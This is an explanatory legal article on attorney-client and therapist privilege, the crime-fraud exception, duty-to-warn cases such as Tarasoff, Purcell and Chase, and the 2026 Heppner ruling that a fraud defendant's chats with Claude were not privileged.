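# Legal privilege for conversations with AI, and its conflict with safety monitoring

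## What legal privilege protects and why it exists

Legal privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a person keep certain confidential communications out of legal proceedings, even when the government or the other side demands them. In the United States, the best-known privilege covers what clients tell their lawyers. No general privilege covers what people tell an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, although many people now ask chatbots questions they would once have taken to a lawyer, a doctor or a therapist. The companies that run the chatbots (the providers) store the conversations, scan them for dangerous use and sometimes report users to the police. American courts began to deal with the consequences in 2025 and 2026, mostly by applying rules from decades-old cases about accountants, prisoners and a sunken tugboat.

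### One fact, four listeners

Suppose a bookkeeper changed the date on an invoice and now hears that prosecutors are asking about it. She tells her lawyer what she did. She also tells a friend, writes about it in her diary and types it into a chatbot.

Prosecutors cannot make a lawyer or a client repeat what the client told the lawyer, unless the client wanted help with a new crime or, in some courts, threatened violence. If the client told a friend the same thing, a prosecutor could subpoena the friend, who would have to answer. American law starts from a general duty to testify, and privileges are rare exceptions to it, as the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996).

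No privilege covers a diary as such, so agents with a valid warrant can take it from her desk. Privilege can cover notes that she writes for her lawyer. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) cites a case in which it covered notes that a client had made in Farsi to help him talk to his attorney. The chatbot conversation may be stored on her laptop and on the provider's servers. On current authority a court can probably obtain it, because Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's chats with Claude were not privileged.

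Privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts. Even if she tells her lawyer about the invoice, prosecutors can still obtain it and question anyone who saw her change it. Litigants sometimes interpret this rule too broadly. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who relied on the rule to demand the notes of a county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. In the law firm's view, she misread it. She could ask witnesses what happened, but that did not entitle her to the lawyer's notes.

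### Privilege, confidentiality and limits on searches

A lawyer also owes clients a duty of confidentiality, which people often mistake for privilege. The duty is broader than privilege because, under the professional conduct rules published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, it applies outside court as well as inside and covers everything the lawyer learns about the matter, whatever the source. But it is also weaker, because the American Bar Association's model rule lets a lawyer disclose client information to comply with a court order. Once a judge orders disclosure, only a privilege can keep the information secret. A company's promise to keep its customers' data private is, at best, a duty of this weaker kind.

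Privilege is also separate from the limits on government searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and in most cases police must first persuade a judge that they have probable cause. The amendment governs how the state obtains a record, while privilege governs whether anyone, including private litigants, may demand or use what the record contains. Police can therefore find privileged material in a lawful search, or obtain unprivileged records through an unlawful one. In *Heppner*, the defence did not challenge the search warrant and argued only about privilege.

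### The elements, the burden and waiver

Federal courts in New York work from a three-part definition. Pooler (2011), in *United States v. Rodriguez*, set it out for the federal appeals court there, in a decision that lawyers usually cite as *United States v. Mejia*, after a co-defendant. The privilege applies when:

1. the communication is between a client and the client's attorney;
2. they meant it to be confidential and in fact kept it confidential;
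3. its purpose was to obtain or provide legal advice.

Whoever claims the privilege has to prove all three elements. In *Estuary Transit District et al. v. Hartford HealthCare Corporation et al* (2026), the parties disputed the third. The court applied the same test and ruled for the plaintiffs, who wanted the document. Judges also read the privilege narrowly, because every successful claim keeps out relevant evidence.

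*Mejia* shows how much the second element matters. In March 2009, Joel Rodriguez was in a federal jail on a drug charge when he phoned his sister. He wanted her to have their brother tell Rodriguez's lawyer that he wished to "cop out", meaning plead guilty, before prosecutors indicted him. Rodriguez knew the jail was recording the call. Prosecutors used part of the recording at trial as evidence that he believed himself guilty, and the appeals court allowed it. Although the message was meant for his lawyer and concerned his plea, it was not privileged because the recording was equivalent to "an unsympathetic third party" listening in. Pooler relied on an earlier ruling from another appeals court, which had refused to protect inmates' recorded conversations with their own lawyers because both sides knew of the recording.

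So monitoring that the speaker knows about can defeat a claim of privilege even if the listener has no interest in the case. But in *Mejia*, Pooler relied on the fact that Rodriguez could have called a lawyer privately, because prison rules forbid staff to monitor properly placed calls to lawyers. A client with no unmonitored way to reach a lawyer would therefore have a better argument. The court also declined to decide whether telling the sister would have defeated the claim on its own.

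The privilege belongs to the client. The Journal of Accountancy summarises a standard that the Supreme Court once proposed, under which clients may refuse to disclose their confidential communications and may stop others, including their lawyers, from disclosing them. The client can also give up, or "waive", the privilege, usually by showing the communication to an outsider. If the bookkeeper forwards her lawyer's email to her friend, she has probably waived the privilege in that email.

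Under Rule 502 of the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), a deliberate disclosure in a federal proceeding waives the privilege for undisclosed communications only if they concern the same subject as the disclosed ones and fairness requires the court to consider both together. An accidental disclosure does not waive the privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. Clients can also lose the privilege without disclosing any communications, for example by defending themselves on the ground that they followed their lawyer's advice.

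### Interpreters, accountants and the necessity test

Courts have never read the first element so literally as to exclude everyone except lawyer and client. Under that reading, a lawyer who used a secretary would destroy the privilege. The leading case on helpers, *United States v. Kovel* (Friendly, 1961), came from the same New York appeals court and concerned a former tax agent who worked for a law firm. When a grand jury investigating one of the firm's clients asked Kovel what the client had told him, he refused to answer. The trial judge thought that no non-lawyer could rely on the privilege and sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt.

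Friendly began with a client who speaks a foreign language. The lawyer might send the client to an interpreter for a literal translation, or to someone who would interview the client in that language and report back with a summary. A lawyer who knew a little of the language might instead have a better speaker in the room, brought by either the lawyer or the client. Friendly saw no good reason to protect some of these conversations and expose others. He wrote that accounting is "a foreign language to some lawyers in almost all cases", so the same reasoning applies to accountants. Under the resulting necessity test, an accountant's presence leaves the privilege intact when it is "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the consultation between client and lawyer.

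The privilege does not apply if the client wants accounting work or the accountant's own advice. It also does not cover what a client tells a personal accountant before taking the same problem to a lawyer. Judge Friendly admitted that this line might look arbitrary. He sent the case back because nobody had established how the client came to be talking to Kovel.

Later courts have mostly tightened the test. Roth and Wexler cite an appeals court that required the helper to be "nearly indispensable" and a New York trial court that held that involving a merely useful outsider costs the client the privilege. Commentators also disagree about helpers whom the client chooses. McGuireWoods' *The Critical Kovel Doctrine Started With a Goofy Analogy* (2025) says that translators and interpreters are usually the only helpers on the client's side whom the privilege covers. Roth and Wexler argue that the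 test has never depended on who picked the helper, and cite a 2020 appeals decision that protected communications involving a consulting firm the client had hired.

On that narrow point, Friendly's opinion supports Roth and Wexler, since it protects both the interpreter a client brings along and the accountant a client hires. The order of events is a harder problem. In a footnote, Friendly left open whether privilege applies when a client tells an accountant something to pass on to the lawyer. His opinion therefore doesn't settle the case of a client who consults a helper alone on the way to seeing a lawyer.

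### Work-product protection

Lawyers also need to prepare cases without handing their files to the other side, and much of that preparation doesn't involve communicating with a client. A separate rule, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), covers this work. In February 1943 a tug sank in the Delaware River and five of its nine crew drowned. Three days later the owners and their insurers hired a law firm, and one of its lawyers, Samuel Fortenbaugh, took signed statements from the survivors. A dead crewman's representative sued and demanded copies of the statements, along with an account of any oral statements by witnesses. Fortenbaugh and the owners refused, and the trial court held them in contempt.

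The Supreme Court agreed with the plaintiff that attorney-client privilege did not apply, since the statements came from witnesses and not from the client, but it protected them anyway. The justices reasoned that if opponents could have a lawyer's papers on demand, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". The plaintiff had also shown no need for the statements, because the survivors had testified at a public hearing and he could interview them himself.

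That last point makes the protection weaker than a privilege. A party who shows sufficient need, for example because a witness has died, can obtain written statements from the other side's file. A lawyer's own impressions and theories are much harder to get. The current federal civil rules keep this distinction. As Roth and Wexler point out, they also cover material that a party prepares personally, although judges disagree about how far that protection extends when no lawyer asked for the material.

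### Candour, dignity and lost evidence

Privilege keeps relevant evidence from courts, sometimes the best evidence available. Judges usually justify this loss by arguing that people speak more openly when their words will stay secret. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) gives the standard version of the argument, which is that lawyers can advise well only if clients tell them everything, and that good advice helps people obey the law.

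*Jaffee* adds the argument that a privilege deprives courts of little evidence. Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer, had shot a man dead and then attended about 50 counselling sessions with a clinical social worker. The man's family sued and wanted the social worker's notes. The Supreme Court refused to give them access, reasoning that without a privilege, damaging admissions of the kind the family hoped to find were "unlikely to come into being".

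That depends on what people would have done without the privilege. Leslie argues in *The Costs of Confidentiality and the Purpose of Privilege* that clients already have good reason to tell their lawyers the truth, because they want good advice. If so, the privilege mostly hides reliable evidence that would have existed without it. The objection looks strongest for companies, which Leslie singles out because a legal mistake can cost them millions, and weaker for a frightened individual or a patient in therapy. There is little data either way.

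Another defence of privilege, which does not depend on the data, is what Roth and Wexler call the dignitary view and trace to the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried. On this view, a person in legal trouble deserves to be able to talk to at least one person who is on their side, and society accepts the loss of evidence out of respect for the person in trouble. This explains very well why a lone defendant facing the state gets the privilege, but less well why corporations, which have no dignity to protect, also get it.

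### How privileges come into being, and how long they last

Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal judges develop privileges case by case, "in the light of reason and experience". Congress adopted the rule in the 1970s in place of a draft that listed nine privileges, including those for lawyers, psychotherapists, spouses and clergy, and would have stopped federal courts from adding more. In the main example, *Jaffee*, the Supreme Court recognized a psychotherapist privilege, partly because all 50 states already had some form of one.

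The power has limits. In civil cases where state law supplies the claim or defence, federal courts apply the state's privilege rules. Some states also do not let their judges add privileges. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 501 Commentary* notes that its rule closely follows California's, under which privileges exist only by statute. Legislatures can also create partial privileges. In 1998 Congress gave accountants' tax advice much the same protection as a lawyer's, though the Journal of Accountancy notes that this protection does not apply in criminal matters.

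The Supreme Court has resisted making an established privilege depend on how badly someone needs the evidence. *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998) was a hard test of that position. In July 1993 Vincent Foster, the deputy White House counsel, consulted the lawyer James Hamilton about an investigation into the firing of White House travel staff. Hamilton later told the justices at oral argument that Foster had asked, before the conversation began, whether it was privileged. Hamilton took three pages of notes. Nine days later Foster killed himself, and federal prosecutors eventually demanded the notes for a criminal investigation.

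An appeals court would have let prosecutors obtain what a dead client had told a lawyer if it was important to a criminal case. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. The majority reasoned that people worry about their reputations and families after death, and that a client cannot know in advance whether a court will one day find the conversation important. The Court had already objected to such uncertainty in *Upjohn*, calling an uncertain privilege "little better than no privilege at all". Justice O'Connor, dissenting, pointed to the worst case, in which an innocent defendant is on trial for a crime to which someone else, now dead, had confessed to a lawyer.

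Legal privilege is hard to apply to chatbot conversations because no licensed professional takes part, and Rakoff held that every recognised privilege requires a human relationship with such a professional. A company also keeps the record, so the user has shared the communication with an outsider from the start.

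## How privilege law treats planned crimes and threats of violence

Even a conversation with a lawyer can be used as evidence in court if it concerns a crime that hasn't happened yet. Two sets of rules govern such conversations, and people often confuse them. The crime-fraud exception determines whether a court may use what a client told a lawyer. Confidentiality rules determine whether a lawyer or therapist may, or must, warn somebody about planned violence. Most courts that have faced the question hold that a professional can be right to warn the police and still be barred from testifying at the trial.

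### Help with a future crime

If a bookkeeper has changed the date on an invoice, privilege covers her question to a lawyer about the penalty she faces, but not a question about how to alter the ledger to match, because she is then seeking help with a new fraud. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that clients need to speak openly about past wrongdoing, but that this need does not justify protecting requests for advice on future wrongdoing.

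The purpose of the conversation matters more than the date of the crime. A client who wants help destroying the evidence of an old crime is planning a new one. Roth and Wexler, who would protect many chatbot conversations, have no doubt that courts should be able to obtain the prompts in which a suspect in recent Florida shootings asked ChatGPT how best to conceal the crime. But a client who asks whether a plan is legal, and drops it on hearing that it isn't, should keep the privilege. Under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's definition in *Purcell v. District Attorney for Suffolk District* (1997), the crime-fraud exception applies if someone sought the lawyer's services to commit or plan what the client knew, or should have known, was a crime or fraud, even if the lawyer was innocent.

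Proving that purpose is hard because the best evidence is usually the conversation itself, which the other side has not seen. In *Zolin*, tax investigators wanted two tapes of conversations with lawyers for an inquiry into L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of the Church of Scientology. They already had partial transcripts from a confidential source. The trial judge read the transcripts and thought they tended to show past fraud, with no clear sign that anyone was planning more, so he left the tapes privileged. The appeals court agreed on stricter grounds, requiring the government to prove the exception entirely from evidence independent of the conversations, which ruled out even the transcripts.

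The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that requirement, since many abuses of the privilege leave no trace outside the conversation. It set out a procedure instead:

1. The party seeking the conversation offers some factual basis for a reasonable, good-faith belief that reading it may reveal evidence of the exception. Any relevant evidence will do if the party obtained it lawfully and no court has found it privileged.
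2. The judge then decides whether to read or listen to the material privately ("in camera"). Relevant considerations include how much material there is, how important it is to the case and how likely it is to settle the matter. The judge can also wait for other evidence.
3. If the judge does look, and finds that the exception does not apply, the conversation stays privileged. A private reading does not end the privilege.

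The justices set a low bar for a judge's private review because it intrudes less than public disclosure. But they refused to let judges read privileged material simply because the government asks, because that would invite "groundless fishing expeditions". They did not decide how much proof a party ultimately needs to show that the exception applies. In *Purcell*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court required a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the exception must be more likely than not to apply.

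### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The crime-fraud exception is hard to apply when someone mentions violence without asking for help committing it. Courts have addressed this problem most directly in cases about therapists.

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

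Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty to use reasonable care to protect an intended victim when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to that person. People often call this a "duty to warn", though depending on the case a therapist might meet it by warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

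The court famously wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." The word "privilege" is misleading here, because the case was about whether a therapist could be liable for keeping quiet and did not decide whether a therapist could give evidence against a patient.

Most states now require or allow therapists to disclose serious threats, though on different terms. Louisiana's statute covers significant threats of physical violence against a clearly identified victim when the patient has the apparent intent and ability to carry them out. Washington's has let therapists alert someone a patient has repeatedly harassed, even without a finding of serious danger. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) cites a proposal by Lior that AI companies could owe a narrow duty of the same kind.

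Lawyers generally have more discretion. Under the American Bar Association's model rule, a lawyer may reveal client information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, but does not have to. A few states, including Florida and Illinois, require disclosure. An older rule, in force in Massachusetts in the 1990s, was broader in one respect because it let lawyers reveal a client's intention to commit any crime.

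### The lawyer who reported an arson plan

Jeffrey Purcell, a lawyer at Greater Boston Legal Services, used that older rule in June 1994. His organization represents people on low incomes in civil cases, and Joseph Tyree came to him about an eviction. Tyree had recently lost his job as a maintenance man in the building where he lived, and a court had ordered him out of his apartment. During the consultation, he threatened to burn the building down. Purcell thought about it at length and then reported the threat to a police lieutenant.

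The next day, constables and police officers went to evict Tyree. They found containers of gasoline, bottles with wicks attached, and gasoline on a hallway floor. Someone had disconnected the smoke detectors. Prosecutors charged Tyree with attempted arson and subpoenaed Purcell to testify about what his client had said. One judge excused Purcell, and the jury could not agree on a verdict. For the second trial, a different judge ordered Purcell to testify, and he took the matter to the state's highest court.

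Nobody disputed that Purcell was entitled to call the police, but the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that this "tells us nothing about the admissibility" of what he disclosed. The rule that permits a warning is an exception to the duty of confidentiality. To use the conversation at trial, prosecutors needed a separate exception to the privilege, and the only one that might apply was the crime-fraud exception.

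The evidence before the court did not support applying the crime-fraud exception. A client who tells a lawyer about a planned crime is not necessarily asking for help with it. Tyree had gone to Purcell for help with an eviction, and nothing showed that he wanted advice on arson.

The district attorney also argued that the privilege may never have covered Tyree's threat to burn down a building, because it didn't sound like a request for legal advice. If that were right, prosecutors would not need the crime-fraud exception. The court left the trial judge to decide whether the privilege applied to Tyree's words, but it refused to read the privilege so narrowly that it would exclude threats even when the crime-fraud exception didn't apply. A statement of intent to commit a crime, made while seeking legal advice, is privileged unless the client wanted help with the crime. The court reasoned that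 a lawyer who hears about a plan may talk the client out of it and, if that fails, can warn someone.

The court also considered what would happen if lawyers who warned about a client's threat could be made to testify about it. Some lawyers would hesitate to warn. Others would first caution clients that certain statements might not stay secret, and clients would then say less, so lawyers would hear about fewer threats. The court therefore told judges to be careful even about the private review that *Zolin* allows, and to consider whether the public interest favours examining a conversation that prosecutors know about only because a lawyer tried to protect people.

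This can make convictions harder to obtain. The first jury had failed to reach a verdict without Purcell's evidence, despite the gasoline in the hallway, so his testimony might well have decided the second trial. But his warning had already served its main purpose, since the police stopped the fire. It had also led them to the gasoline and the bottles, and the court's ruling concerned only Purcell's testimony about the conversation. This kind of privilege can therefore coexist with warnings that give the police a lead.

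### Can prosecutors call the therapist?

The U.S. Supreme Court left unclear how the psychotherapist privilege applies to threats of violence. When it recognised the privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, the case about the police officer's counselling sessions, it refused to let trial judges weigh a patient's privacy against the need for evidence in each case. Yet in footnote 19 the Court said it did "not doubt" that the privilege must sometimes give way, for example when only a therapist's disclosure could avert a serious threat of harm.

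The footnote could mean that privilege should never stop a therapist from warning others about a threat, or that a therapist who has given such a warning may later testify for the prosecution. The Court did not have to decide which in *Jaffee*, because the dispute was about a past shooting and not a future threat.

In *United States v. Glass* (1998), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit read the footnote as a "dangerous-patient exception" to the privilege. Glass had told his psychotherapist that he wanted to kill the President. The court said that a therapist may testify if the threat was serious when the patient made it and disclosure was the only means of preventing the harm. The government had not met this demanding test. Glass's therapist had released him after the threat, and nobody had shown that disclosure was the only way to protect the President.

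The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Hayes* (2000) rejected the exception altogether. Roy Lee Hayes, a postal worker with severe depression and psychotic symptoms, told several clinicians that he wanted to kill his supervisor, Veda Odle. One of the clinicians, James Van Dyke, said he had twice warned Hayes that he could not keep such threats secret. In March 1998 Hayes described Odle's house to Van Dyke and explained when she would be alone. Van Dyke consulted a supervisor and a lawyer, then warned Odle. Prosecutors charged Hayes with threatening a federal official, but the indictment included only threats he had made to clinicians. Prosecutors had no case without the clinicians' evidence, and the trial judge dismissed the indictment.

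The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It read footnote 19 as referring to proceedings that protect people, such as a hearing on whether to commit a patient to hospital, where a therapist may need to testify. A criminal trial comes later, when the patient is unlikely to carry out the threat, and the court thought that prison would probably make his illness worse. It also did not accept that Van Dyke's warnings ended the privilege, because telling a patient that you may have to protect a victim is very different from telling him that you may help to convict him.

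Judge Boggs, dissenting, thought this distinction was too demanding. Hayes had been told three times that clinicians would report his threats, and he went on to explain how he would kill Odle. Boggs would have allowed testimony about anything a patient says after such a warning.

The fullest argument for separating warnings from testimony is in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Chase* (2003). In August 1999 Steven Chase showed his psychiatrist, Kay Dieter, a day planner with a list of names and addresses, including those of two FBI agents, and said he had thought about killing the people on it. That October, after his condition seemed to worsen, Dieter took legal advice and told the local police. The FBI contacted her, and her supervisors asked her to try to learn more from Chase at his next appointment. She saw him again without telling him any of this. At trial she testified about his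 threats.

The judges held that Dieter was right to alert the authorities and that the trial judge was wrong to admit her testimony. They distinguished "the goals of protection and proof". A warning addresses a present danger, while a trial usually establishes what somebody did, and by then the patient may be stable and harmless. They also expected patients to keep much more trust in a therapist who can disclose threats only to protect people. Cheon and colleagues similarly argue that even if a company is justified in reporting a chatbot conversation to the police, using it to punish the user needs its own justification.

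Despite the psychiatrist's testimony, the jury acquitted Chase on the count that rested on his therapy sessions. It convicted him for telling a clinic telephone operator that people would die if agents came for him. No privilege covered that statement, so the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. The court cited cases like this, in which the patient repeats the threat to someone else, as one reason to think the privilege hinders prosecutors less than they fear, though *Hayes* is an obvious counterexample.

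In *United States v. Auster* (2008), the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result without adopting the dangerous-patient exception. John Auster, a retired New Orleans police officer, received workers' compensation benefits. He had often threatened people during therapy, and he knew that his therapists passed the threats on. When the company managing his claim announced that it would cut part of his benefits, he told his therapist that he would respond with violence. The therapist wrote to the company, and prosecutors charged Auster with extortion, arguing that he had intended the letter to frighten the company into paying. The court held that he had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, so the privilege never covered the threat.

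The facts in *Auster* were unusual because, on the government's account, the patient was using his therapist as a messenger. A court could probably have reached the same result by saying that he was using therapy to commit a crime. But the opinion's reasoning extends to anyone who has received a clear warning, which makes it the most worrying of these decisions for chatbot users. A provider that publishes a policy of scanning conversations and reporting threats could be giving users the same notice that Auster's therapists gave him. The best reply, from *Chase*, is that someone who knows about disclosure for one purpose has not accepted it for every purpose.

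Later decisions have mostly favoured the patient. In *United States v. Ghane* (2012), the Eighth Circuit sided with the Sixth and Ninth Circuits. It still upheld Ghane's conviction for possessing potassium cyanide as a chemical weapon, because his psychiatrist's testimony had made no difference to the jury's verdict. Judge Loken wrote separately that he would have followed Boggs and found that Ghane had waived the privilege. State courts are divided too. *Threatening Statements and the Therapist-Client Privilege* (2016) describes the Minnesota case of Jerry Expose, who received a 28-month sentence after his therapist testified about a threat he had made in anger management therapy. The state's appeals courts ruled the testimony inadmissible because Minnesota's privilege has no exception for threats.

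California's evidence code explicitly removes the privilege when a therapist reasonably believes that the patient is dangerous and that disclosure is necessary to prevent the danger. New Hampshire's courts can override the privilege when prosecutors show an "essential need" for the defendant's communications. The state's Supreme Court accepted that prosecutors had shown this need in a case about an alleged threat of a mass shooting, according to Mealey's *New Hampshire High Court Affirms Privilege Piercing; Concurrence Notes Qualms* (2026). The concurring opinion criticised the precedents that allow courts to override the privilege in this way.

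### Do people talk less when secrecy has limits?

All these rulings depend on a guess about how patients behave. The Sixth and Ninth Circuits assume that patients who can tolerate the risk of a warning would stop talking if their therapists might also testify. The Fifth Circuit found this implausible, arguing that once a therapist has warned the person the patient hates most, testifying would do little further damage to the patient's trust. Therapists can also testify at commitment hearings, and a patient who is locked up may not care much whether it is in a hospital or a prison.

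The cases offer some support for the sceptics. Hayes kept describing his plan after repeated warnings, and Auster's therapist wrote that Auster had reported homicidal intentions despite knowing about the duty to warn. But courts see only the patients who kept talking, because someone who heard the warning and said nothing would never produce a case.

Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Jaffee*, asked how psychotherapy had thrived before the privilege existed if patients needed the privilege to speak honestly. This is a good objection to the strongest version of the candour argument, but it shows only that some patients will talk without a privilege. It doesn't show how many avoid therapy or withhold information that might matter in court.

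For a study published in 1989, Fred Zacharias surveyed lawyers and clients in one county in upstate New York. Only about three in ten former clients said they had told their lawyer something they would have withheld without a promise of confidentiality. Daniel Shuman and Myron Weiner studied therapy patients in Texas in the early 1980s and likewise found little sign that patients relied on a legal privilege.

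These results suggest that most people talk to professionals for reasons unrelated to evidence law. They are weaker evidence about people with something serious to hide. Both studies were local and relied on self-reports. They also drew on people who had sought help, so they could easily miss those deterred by the lack of secrecy. Three in ten may not be a small share if it includes most of the clients with dangerous or incriminating things to say.

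Griffin Edwards (2014) studied how duties to warn affected homicide rates. States adopted these duties at different times, and some required warnings while others only permitted them. Edwards used this variation to compare changes in homicide rates across states, controlling for fixed differences between them. He estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5 percent. Justice Clark had predicted in his *Tarasoff* dissent that the duty would drive patients away from treatment and lead to more violence.

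The estimate matters because it measures the outcome the duty is meant to improve, but there are good reasons to doubt its size. In a country with 20,000 homicides a year, 5 percent would mean 1,000 extra deaths, and it seems unlikely that so many killers would otherwise have confided in a therapist who could have stopped them. States did not adopt these duties at random, so other changes around the same time may explain some of the increase. Homicide totals also cannot show whether patients stopped talking, therapists stopped accepting dangerous patients, or neither happened. Finally, Edwards studied the effect of requiring therapists to warn, so his result provides little evidence on the question that divides the appeals courts, which is whether patients who would confide in a therapist despite a possible warning would stop if the therapist might also testify.

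## United States v. Heppner: a defendant's chats with Claude

In the therapy cases, the patient had at least confided in a professional whose conversations the law normally protects. Bradley Heppner, a Dallas executive under investigation for fraud, had lawyers, but he worked on his defence by typing into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Judge Rakoff's *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026) was, as far as the judge and the parties knew, the first American decision on whether such chats are privileged. Rakoff ruled that Heppner's chats had never been privileged, so the crime-fraud exception played no part in the decision.

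### The documents

Heppner was chairman of GWG Holdings, a listed company that sold bonds mostly to small investors and retirees. Prosecutors accused him of taking more than $150 million from it. According to *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), he invented a $141 million debt to a shell company he secretly controlled, then used GWG's money to pay it off.

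When Heppner used Claude in 2025, he had already received a grand jury subpoena and knew from his lawyers' discussions with the government that he was the target. His lawyers hadn't suggested using a chatbot. He used Claude to produce reports that outlined a defence strategy and the arguments he might make on the facts and the law. Some of what he typed in had come from his lawyers, and he later shared the reports with them.

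A grand jury indicted Heppner in October 2025. FBI agents arrested him in early November and searched his home, taking documents and electronic devices. His lawyers told prosecutors that about 31 of the documents recorded exchanges with Claude, and claimed privilege over them. The prosecutors agreed to set them aside unread until the judge ruled.

Rakoff ruled for the government at a hearing on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later. Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says* reports that defence lawyer Benjamin O'Neil warned at the hearing that using the documents at trial could make his own firm a witness. This was presumably because some of the information in them had come from the firm.

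### Three elements, and at least two failures

Rakoff applied the three-part definition from *Mejia*, the case about the recorded jail call, and found that the documents failed at least two parts and perhaps all three.

The judge found that the claim failed on the first part alone, because Claude is not an attorney and a discussion of the law between two non-lawyers is not privileged. He also considered the argument that a chatbot is only software, like a cloud-based word processor. He replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either, and cited an article by Ira Robbins for the view that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship".

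On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on the February version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025). As he read it, Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's answers, used both for training, and reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. It could disclose personal data in connection with a dispute or lawsuit even without a subpoena. Heppner therefore had no more reason to expect confidentiality than a prisoner on a recorded phone line. Rakoff accepted that a client's confidential notes for a lawyer are different, but Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with Claude.

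Rakoff called the third element, purpose, a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude expressly to talk to them. Rakoff thought this didn't help because they hadn't told him to use Claude, so the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and it had answered that it wasn't a lawyer and recommended consulting one.

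This is the least convincing part of the opinion. Claude's stock answer to a prosecutor's question is poor evidence of what Heppner wanted when he used Claude to work out his defence. It's also hard to see how any client acting alone could meet this test, since Claude's advice doesn't count because Claude isn't a lawyer, and his lawyers' advice counts only if they told him to use Claude.

Sharing the documents with the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff followed long-established law on this point, writing that unprivileged communications are not "alchemically changed into privileged ones" when a client passes them on.

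### Direction by counsel

Practising lawyers have paid a lot of attention to Rakoff's remark that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a skilled professional acting as the lawyers' agent. Rakoff cited *Kovel*, the case about the accountant at a law firm. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats a lawyer's direction as perhaps the best available way to protect a client's AI work, but only if the direction is genuine and documented. Labelling research "for counsel" afterwards won't work. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) likewise recommends that businesses set up legal chatbots as agents of their lawyers.

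The remark did not affect the outcome, since nobody had directed Heppner to use Claude. It is also hard to reconcile with what Rakoff said about confidentiality. Anthropic's privacy policy is the same no matter who suggests the chat. If the company's right to disclose a conversation defeats confidentiality, a lawyer's instruction to use the same consumer account shouldn't restore it. Kovel, by contrast, worked for the law firm and refused to tell a grand jury what the client had said. So either the confidentiality ruling is less absolute than it sounds, or lawyers should be more careful about relying on the remark.

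### Waiver and work product

A footnote in the opinion could affect many more clients. O'Neil had suggested in passing that the documents were privileged because they contained information from the defence team. Rakoff answered that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as he would have by sharing it with any other outsider. On that reasoning, a client who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to get a plain-English version waives any privilege in that email.

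Rakoff didn't say whether prosecutors could then demand the original email from the lawyer. Roth and Wexler think such a demand should fail. They imagine a client who tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank, then records both the robbery and the conversation in his diary that night. Police with a warrant can read the diary, but the entry doesn't entitle anyone to subpoena the lawyer. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Rakoff treated Anthropic as a second reader, which a diary doesn't have.

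Rakoff also rejected work-product protection. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has said the doctrine protects material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel", and Heppner's lawyers conceded that he had acted on his own. They also conceded that the documents didn't reflect their strategy when he wrote them, though they affected it later. The defence pointed to a federal criminal rule that shields documents "made by the defendant" while preparing a case. Rakoff replied that this rule limits what a defendant must hand over in pretrial discovery, whereas the FBI had found these documents in a search.

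The defence's other authority was *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge of the same court had protected a litigant's own material without requiring a lawyer's direction. Rakoff disagreed with it, on the ground that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. (Two other federal trial courts sided with litigants who had no lawyers and used chatbots to prepare their cases.)

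Roth and Wexler call this a plain mistake, since the federal rules cover what parties prepare themselves. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) reply in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* that Rakoff had little choice. A trial judge must follow the appeals court above him, and the Second Circuit has used the "behest of counsel" wording in criminal cases for more than 20 years. This is a good defence of the judge, but it does less to justify the rule, which the appeals court could still fix. The same Second Circuit decision said the criminal rules had codified the doctrine, and the text of those rules plainly includes documents that defendants make themselves.

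Even then, Heppner might not have kept the documents from prosecutors. Roth and Wexler acknowledge that the government might have shown a substantial need for them, which can overcome work-product protection.

### Would the necessity test have saved him?

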